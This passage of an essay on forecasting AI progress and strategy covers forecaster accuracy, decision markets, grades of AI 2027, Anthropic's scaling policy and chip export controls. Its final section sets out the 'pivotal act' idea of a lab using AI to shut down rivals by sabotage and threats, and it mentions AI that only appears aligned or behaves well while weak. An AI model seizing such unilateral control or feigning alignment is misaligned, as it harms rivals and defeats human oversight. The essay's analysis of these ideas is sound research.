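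Evans and his co-authors also reviewed 104 papers with more than 41,000 forecasters. They compared six ways of pooling forecasts, such as using the average or the most pessimistic one, to choose between two policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome. Some of these methods beat random guessing, but Evans and his co-authors describe the forecasts' performance as weak to moderate in certain tasks.

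Forecasts of the size of an effect err more consistently, and tend to be too high. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was still a good guide to its actual effect. Academics did slightly better than others, but experts in the relevant field did no better than other academics. People who were more confident were less accurate.

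Experience reduces this optimism but doesn't remove it. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) finds that even the most experienced behavioural scientists overestimate the effects of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented. Their remaining bias was larger than the difference in bias between them and novices. Evidence of failure may not help much either. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters remained too optimistic after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and self-described experts in the area were especially reluctant to change their minds.

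If forecasters are equally optimistic about two new policies, their optimism won't change how they rank the two, but it will make both look too good compared with doing nothing. Suppose a rule does 6 units of harm and 5 units of good, and forecasters overestimate the good by half, at 7.5. They will recommend a rule that does more harm than good. Supporters of a new AI treaty or a national AI project could make this mistake when they compare it with carrying on as before, since both groups are predicting the effects of an intervention.

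### AI forecasters

Language models now predict the results of such trials fairly well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans economists register before running a study and asked for the expected effect and a range. The models had no web access, and Vivalt used only studies whose results appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff to keep the models from recalling the answers.

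She measured effects in standard deviations to combine outcomes as different as wages and test scores. An effect of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) on the same questions.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
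| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of Astra's remaining error comes from the trials, which measure effects imperfectly. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that part, Astra's error was 62% lower than the error from predicting no effect.

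The models' uncertainty estimates were also mostly accurate. Ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Bernard's human participants were overconfident as a group, though they answered different questions. Predicting a study's results from earlier evaluations of the same type of programme was less accurate than Astra's predictions. This method gave a median error of 0.093 in a set of evaluations that Vivalt had collected for earlier work.

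These results are good evidence that causal effects in social life can be predicted to some extent, but they support only limited conclusions about AI strategies. Vivalt warns that the studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and the models did tend to do better on longer plans. Nobody has a comparable plan for a worldwide AI slowdown, with a defined population and a date for measuring the outcome. Astra came out in 2026, so nobody can have scored it on a forecast ten years ahead. Testing it on old long-run trials wouldn't solve this, since its training data may have included the results.

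AI has also caught up with people on state forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, who each answered 20 questions from a set of 200. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on this benchmark. But predicting an election as well as a superforecaster does not show that a model can predict what would happen under a different voting system.

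### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows that people with good credentials can keep disagreeing about a distant catastrophe. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages over several months. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's accuracy, so participants had a reason to share good arguments.

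You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an anonymous reference entry, reports that neither AI experts nor superforecasters persuaded the other group to revise its long-term estimates much. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, still about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The entry suggests that the groups disagreed more about how to weigh the evidence than about the evidence itself. The experts gave more weight to what is new about AI, and the superforecasters to how rarely technologies have caused catastrophes.

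A gap of this size matters for some decisions. In an earlier example, a rule that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth was worth having if that risk was above 0.1%, so both groups should have supported it. If the rule's costs were ten times as high, it would be worth having only if the risk was above 1%, so the median expert would support it and the median superforecaster would oppose it.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the superforecasters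 gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the Olympiad question should, given that result, now favour the experts by almost four to one.

But in the same check, the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about the technologies they work on. Those results also concern only what AI can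 do, such as winning a gold medal, and a person can predict that without knowing whether the system could kill anyone.

The two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it beat the no-change rule only weakly and didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes how well the simple rules did to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

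The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants were no clear guide to the chance of extinction.

This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to the long-term question. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck hides real correlations. If accuracy scores are partly noise,

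observed correlation = true correlation × √R

where *R* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If *R* were 25%, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. More answers in 2030 will help, including to the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

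It will be much longer before the extinction estimates can be scored. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a sceptical commentary on a forecasting tournament, compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls, which measure what people believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose *reciprocal scoring* for such questions, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgements. Someone who reasons carefully about the evidence should find it easier to predict the judgements of a group that does the same. But if everyone in the group thinks a pause is useless because it is unfashionable to think otherwise, the surest way to score well is to predict that view, even if it is wrong.

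### Finding early signs

Some disagreements about 2100 might narrow if people agreed in advance which earlier events should change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear conditions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that risk.

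A question's *value of information* depends on both answers. As a simplified example, suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 5.5%, while its absence would lower it to 0.5%. The expected change is

(0.1 × 4.5) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.9 percentage points

Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a one in a thousand chance. The expected change in the estimate is about 0.1 percentage points, so the less dramatic question is better.

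The team compared 13 interview questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the interview questions were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-rated interview question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Another was whether AI systems would, for instance, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

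McCaslin and colleagues stress that they had few participants, who had to answer quickly. Nobody will know before 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The ratings also suggest a practical difficulty, since a government that waited for large-scale deaths before choosing a strategy would be choosing too late.

A question can be informative about extinction but useless for choosing between strategies. In the earlier example, knowing how difficult alignment is would not help, because path A was 4 points better in every case. To help a government choose, researchers would have to ask how much an event would change the difference between two strategies. One of the popular questions in the comparison was about restrictions on computing power, which are closer to a strategy. But people who change their estimate when they hear of a restriction may be reacting to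 what it implies about the danger rather than to its effects.

### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

Suppose half of all possible worlds are alarming, with frequent AI accidents, and half are calm. A pause makes both kinds of world safer, but governments are much more likely to pause when they are alarmed.

| | Alarming worlds | Calm worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pause | 80% | 10% |
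| Catastrophe with a pause | 30% | 3% |
| Catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 5% |

Out of 1,000 worlds, 450 pause (400 alarming and 50 calm). On average, 121.5 of these end in catastrophe (120 alarming and 1.5 calm), or 27%. Of the other 550 worlds (100 alarming and 450 calm), 62.5 end in catastrophe on average, or about 11%. A forecaster who says that catastrophe is more than twice as likely after a pause is correct.

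A government that refuses to pause because of the conditional forecasts makes a serious mistake. If all 1,000 worlds paused, 150 alarming worlds and 15 calm ones would have catastrophes, a rate of 16.5%. If none paused, 200 alarming worlds and 25 calm ones would, a rate of 22.5%. Pausing cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, but the conditional forecasts make it appear to raise the risk by 16 points. This is because alarming worlds make up 89% of those that pause and only 18% of those that don't, so the forecasts mostly compare alarming worlds with calm ones.

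This can happen even if governments behave more similarly in the two kinds of world. If governments paused in 65% of calm worlds and 80% of alarming ones, both conditional forecasts would be about 18% and the pause would appear to have no effect.

Bernard's and Otis's participants didn't face this problem, because the programmes were assigned at random, so who got one didn't depend on how well they would have done without it. National policies usually aren't assigned at random, so forecasts about them can have this problem. In *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it uses conditional policy forecasts to identify the most promising policies. Someone using those forecasts to choose a policy needs to know whether they are also forecasts of the policy's causal effects.

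### Decision markets

A *decision market* runs one prediction market for each option and lets the prices guide the choice. For a pause, traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe follows a pause, and returns their money if nobody pauses. A trader who pays *x* dollars expects a profit of

P(pause) × [P(catastrophe | pause) − x]

which is zero when *x* is the conditional probability. With the figures above, the contract should trade at 27 cents and the matching contract for no pause at 11 cents. Traders who know perfectly well that a pause reduces the danger still have no reason to move these prices, because they would lose money by doing so. The market can be efficient and its advice wrong.

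One remedy is to split the market, with separate contracts for alarming and calm worlds. The prices would then show the chance of catastrophe falling from 40% to 30% in alarming worlds and from 5% to 3% in calm ones. But someone must define "alarming" before trading starts, and measure it. If governments also respond to something the definition leaves out, such as secret intelligence, part of the bias remains. Each split also leaves fewer traders in each market.

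Alternatively, a government could promise to decide as soon as trading ends, using only information that the traders also have. Its decision would then reveal nothing more about the danger. If nobody could yet tell an alarming world from a calm one, pauses would be equally common in both, and the prices would settle at the correct 16.5 and 22.5 cents. But the government would have to ignore its own intelligence reports, which may be the best evidence available, and traders would have to believe that it would do so.

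A lottery removes the bias more reliably. Suppose a lottery replaces the government's decision 10% of the time, choosing pause or no pause with equal probability, and the market refunds every trade unless the lottery decides. When the lottery decides, a pause is equally likely however dangerous the world is, so the contracts again trade at 16.5 and 22.5 cents. But the lottery would impose the worse option 5% of the time, which in this example adds 0.3 percentage points to the average risk of catastrophe compared with always pausing. Each contract would also count only 5% of the time, so traders would need much larger stakes to make careful research worthwhile.

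Long-range markets have other problems under any of these schemes. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 38 cents today for a guaranteed dollar in 20 years. And nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so the market would have to use a substitute measure, such as the number of serious AI accidents. A strategy that reduces accidents might still raise the risk of extinction if it leads companies to trust systems that behave well only while they are weak.

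Few governments would decide by lottery whether to pause AI, but a regulator could more easily use a lottery to choose which of a hundred companies get outside audits first, and then score forecasts of the audits' effect on accidents. This would test part of an AI strategy in the way Otis tested policies. It couldn't measure how a worldwide slowdown would change the behaviour of rival governments, because all hundred companies would face the same rival governments.

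## How predictions about AI and AI strategies have turned out

People have published forecasts of AI's progress, and a few have predicted the effects of particular policies. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check, although nobody has assigned AI strategies by lottery to compare their effects.

### A forecast from 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a story of AI's next five years. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, took it as given when he wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He and Clara Collier graded the story in her interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

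Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would spend over $100 million on training runs and earn it back in 2023. He expected developers to lose interest in simply making models bigger and to let them work longer before answering, in groups that check one another's work. Developers now call such systems agents. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, with no extra economic growth from AI by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that he predicted American limits on chip sales to China, though he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

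In his story, AI-written propaganda and AI censorship split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives, which did not happen. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse that year. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research.

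Kokotajlo says he asked what engineers could obviously do next with existing technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years. His largest errors were about how media companies, political groups and chip manufacturers would behave. Choosing between AI strategies requires many predictions of that kind. He got one roughly right, about the chip limits.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks because the story gave few probabilities, and its writer and an interviewer who admired it did the grading. People also remember the story because so much of it came true, and Cowen had warned against judging forecasters by those famous for being right. Other confident predictions failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the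 Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They wanted specific claims to discuss, so they accepted that the details made the whole story less likely. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030.

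The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. The last row of the table comes from a later check, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
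| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models' lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |

For each measurable prediction, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%. The graders averaged within each subject first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple mean of all 15 was 75%.

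By August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors put the pace at 70–90%, and used 75% in their calculations. They had meanwhile dropped some expired predictions, including the coding scores for mid-2025, where the best model had gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from dropping those predictions.

The scenario also forecast how quickly AI systems would become able to complete longer software tasks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures this as the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. Actual progress was 104% of the pace in the scenario's underlying model, but only 66% of the pace in the accompanying graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

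The scenario also got a low grade for its predictions of how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they now think they overestimated how much AI was already helping at the starting point.

Modest errors in the predicted pace matter to a planner. Coding automation would come in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. A government that needs two years to negotiate a treaty would be late in both cases, but one that needs a year could use the extra months.

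The political predictions did less well. In the scenario, China's government consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and his co-authors found no sign of this. The scenario's central claim about danger, that an AI system could appear to share its developers' aims without sharing them, has no grade. A reader pointed out in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong. The grades so far mostly cover predictions about how fast AI improves.

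### Ahead of schedule or far behind it

In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger revision followed in November, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives

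1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. All of these forecasters now think an AI researcher better than the best human ones will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They seem to have underestimated how soon the acceleration would come, even though many people thought they were too excited about AI.

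But METR's result is an estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could help competitors speed up too, and METR says that much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. Such reports are unreliable. In an earlier randomised METR trial, software developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report left out too much.

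The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* was wrong by a factor of more than 100. He used records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At Google, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for badly posed tasks. In the scenario's chart, AI systems could by then complete tasks that would take a person several months.

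Naam and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. The chart used METR's benchmark scale, on which tasks are tidy and have clear answers, and its makers had said that real work might be harder. Naam accepts this, but people had expected a gap of perhaps tenfold between benchmark and real tasks. A 100-fold gap is about seven doublings, so it would close in 28 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months. By Naam's figures for OpenAI, that length is growing much more slowly.

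AI can accelerate research a lot while failing at most long tasks, because a researcher can use it for hundreds of short ones. Whether this acceleration leads to AI that improves itself without people depends on how soon AI can do the long tasks. Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

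Part of the dispute will be settled soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A critic of the scenario made opposite predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate already counts against that prediction, unless "meaningfully" means improvement without human help.

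### Panels and crowds

Groups of forecasters have overestimated some kinds of AI progress and underestimated others. In a survey about AI in 2025, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' total revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Benchmark results are therefore a partial test of their wider views, though someone could expect high scores and still think that benchmarks are a poor measure of real work.

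Expert panels have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, for example, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also runs a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

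Some AI forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved later. In 2023 the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was around 2026, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. This doesn't show that the 2023 forecast was badly wrong, since a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. The question also requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, including one on an old video game, and a developer may not care whether its system passes them all.

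A forecast can get most of its inputs right and still be far off. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated when AI would have enough computing power to transform the economy. According to a passage by Alexander, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's grades, she roughly predicted both spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had said she was least sure of this input. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

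Forecasts of AI progress also depend on strategy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarified that the dates assume development as fast as the technology permits. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have used these forecasts to argue for a slowdown, but if one happens, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

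### A promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models if the safeguards weren't ready. It hoped that other developers would adopt similar rules and that competition would then become a "race to the top", because a company would have to solve its safety problems before it could build stronger models. Amodei presented such policies as a prototype for regulation.

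This combined the predictions that others would copy the policy, that Anthropic and its imitators would keep to it when that became expensive, and that the result would be safer than if Anthropic had promised nothing. None of these predictions had a probability or a date.

Other companies did copy it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks, so the hope that the policies would be a model for legislation also partly came true. But each company chose its own limits and judged its own compliance.

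Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about 29 months. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the top American companies were then within about two months of one another, so this exception probably applies most of the time. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

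Other parts of the policy lasted longer. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter level of protection, ASL-3, to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But the company never announced a pause under the old rules, so it dropped its most important promise, the promise to pause, before anyone saw it tested. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that others would copy the policy and a 20% chance that the pause would survive competition would have done well. Someone who simply approved or disapproved of the policy could claim to have been right either way.

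We can't observe how companies would have behaved if Anthropic had promised nothing. OpenAI might have written its framework anyway. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea to the whole industry, and the British government was asking developers to publish safety policies before its summit that November. Comparing early and late adopters of such rules wouldn't solve this, because the more careful companies probably adopted them first, just as doctors gave treatment A to the patients with large kidney stones.

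We also cannot know what would have happened if governments had passed strict laws in 2023. Critics of voluntary rules think these rules reduced the pressure on legislators to act, while supporters think they gave legislators something workable to copy. The Californian law is consistent with both views. Without the companies' promises, it might have come earlier or been stricter, or it might never have passed.

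It is easier to judge whether Anthropic keeps its remaining commitments. In November 2026, Cotra said that METR's findings seemed to put Anthropic past its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anyone who expects voluntary rules to hold can now predict whether Anthropic will agree that it has crossed the threshold, and whether it will adopt the safeguards that follow or revise the threshold.

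### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the American government stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The month before, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that if the controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only America and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time, when it arrived in about 2026 or 2027.

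Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, warned in 2023 that if China couldn't buy American chips, it would build its own. In 2025 he called the controls a failure that had given Chinese companies the motive and the government support to catch up. Nvidia was losing sales because of the controls, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers.

Both could be right. Controls might hold back Chinese models for several years while Chinese chipmakers learn to replace the imports, and then leave America with less influence than before. Suppose they add 4 months to America's lead in each of the first five years and take 2 months from it in each of the following fifteen. The total is (5 × 4) − (15 × 2) = −10 months, but anyone who checked in the fourth year would have called the policy a success. They would have been right if powerful AI arrived in the fifth year and the lead at that moment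 decided everything.

American developers have kept a small lead over Chinese ones. By August 2026, the best Chinese models were about four months behind on the index that Lifland and his co-authors used, which combines many benchmarks. They suspected that the real gap was wider, because a four-month lag would imply that China already had a match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it didn't seem to have one. *AI 2027* had predicted that China would have about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and they still thought that figure was reasonable.

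Some advocates of controls had expected a larger lead. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander assumed that the leading companies would stay a year or two ahead of the best open models, which anyone can download. Many of the strongest open models now come from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged America to lock down its AI secrets and outrun China, and predicted that open models would fade. In *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), an outside grader calls this prediction the essay's clearest error and thinks it weakens the geopolitical argument.

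There is evidence that the chip shortage hurt Chinese developers. The founder of DeepSeek, the best known of them, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on Nvidia chips designed to stay just within the 2022 limits, which the US government tightened a year later. Its success therefore doesn't show what a Chinese company could do under strict controls.

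The Chinese government had been funding self-reliance in chips since at least 2014. In 2022, before the controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already producing chips of the same generation as the advanced one it made for a phone Huawei released in 2023. Supporters of Huang's view can cite that phone, and the controls may have sped up China's progress, but a rise in Chinese output after 2022 isn't enough by itself to determine by how much.

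The effect of the controls on the lead is

gap with controls − gap without controls

and only the first term is known, at about 4 months. If Chinese developers with free access to chips would have drawn level, the controls are worth 4 months. If they would have been 7 months behind, because they would have economised less and their government would have spent less on chips, the controls have cost America 3 months. Someone who can't rule out either case has a range of −3 to +4, and measuring the present gap more precisely would barely narrow it.

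The US government also kept changing the policy. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and in July it allowed them again. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200. Supporters of controls can say the government never properly tried them, and opponents can say the damage was done in 2022.

Several predictions cannot be tested yet. Amodei's can be tested by the end of 2027, but only if China fails to get millions of advanced chips. Huang's implies that Chinese companies will train leading models mainly on Chinese chips and that Chinese chipmakers will win customers abroad. Even if both happen, that would not show whether the export controls caused them. But if Chinese chips are still scarce and inferior in 2030, his warning will look much weaker.

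### What forecasters could have written down

Imagine that two people had recorded forecasts of the gap in 2022.

| | Gap in 2026 with controls | Gap in 2026 without controls |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 4 months | 0 months |
| Second forecaster | 4 months | 7 months |

Both get a perfect score, although one supports the controls and the other opposes them. The same difficulty arose with the two forecasters who agreed about North Korea's bomb but disagreed about the regime.

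They could have learned more by recording why they expected these results. The first forecaster presumably thinks computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, so their models should fall further behind after Washington tightens the rules and catch up after it relaxes them. The second should expect Chinese chip production to speed up after each tightening and to lose government support after each relaxation. Washington's reversals in 2025 offer a rough test of both explanations.

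It is only rough because companies stockpile chips when they expect a ban, and a new factory takes years to build. The American government also doesn't change its rules at random. If it tightens them whenever Chinese models are catching up, the gap will tend to be small after a tightening even when the controls work, just as catastrophes were more common after a pause in the earlier example. Because there are only a handful of changes to study, forecasters have to rely mostly on their explanation of how the controls work.

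## One developer acting alone or many institutions together, argued from mechanisms

When there are too few past cases to compare, people can still argue from mechanisms, meaning the steps by which one event would cause the next. A dispute that began in 2022, over what the first developer of safe advanced AI should do about its rivals, shows how much such arguments can establish. The developer could plan to stop all of them itself, or many institutions could bring that about together.

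### The case for acting alone

A *pivotal act* is a single act by one person, organisation or AI system that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the definition is deliberately narrow because people are tempted to stretch the term to cover anything that might help a little.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out the usual argument for planning a pivotal act. Advanced AI could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. Even if the first group to build it makes it safe, another project will probably build an unsafe version if the others carry on. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force, including sabotage and threats. Critch had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He agrees about both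 dangers but rejects the conclusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks no mild version of such an act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch quotes this with approval in a June 2022 sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, but takes it as a reason why no single group should try, while Yudkowsky concludes that anything that works will be frightening.

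### Critch's chain of predictions

Critch expects that a lab planning to shut down its rivals with AI will cause harm long before it builds the AI. The lab must hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, so other organisations distrust it and stop cooperating with it. As the lab grows, its staff start to see anyone who disagrees as a possible traitor, and they get on badly. If the lab does build the AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves, and they may act rashly and raise the risk of extinction.

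Meanwhile, staff who change jobs tell the rivals about the plan. The rivals fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks, partly to impose their own ideas first.

Critch thinks a lab has a better option than stopping its rivals itself. Before it builds AI that could do that, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He accepts that humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. His sequel calls the alternative a *pivotal process*, in which several states and companies each carry out part of a large change. He considers this safer and more practical than relying on one lab, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

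The harms he predicts are largely separate, so his case against a pivotal act can survive if one of them doesn't occur. If partners stay away, for example, the lab would still be worse off even if its staff got on well. His hope for regulation is more fragile because it needs every step to work. Outsiders must believe what they see and pass rules in time that bind all the serious developers. A pivotal act also needs every step to work, since the lab must build the AI first, make it safe, stop its rivals and keep them stopped. Both plans are therefore easier to argue against than to defend.

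### Testing the links

| Prediction | When the effect would appear | Comparable cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners stay away | Within months | Organisations with openly hostile aims | A lab announces the plan and keeps its partners |
| Staff distrust one another | Within a few years | Secret weapons programmes | Such a lab has few departures or leaks |
| The lab uses its power rashly | Once it has the AI | America's early monopoly on nuclear weapons | It could act alone but waits and consults |
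| Rivals race harder | Within a few years | Arms races | Rivals learn of the plan and don't change course |
| Outsiders regulate | Months to years | Reactions to other dangerous research | Alarming demonstrations lead to no binding rules |
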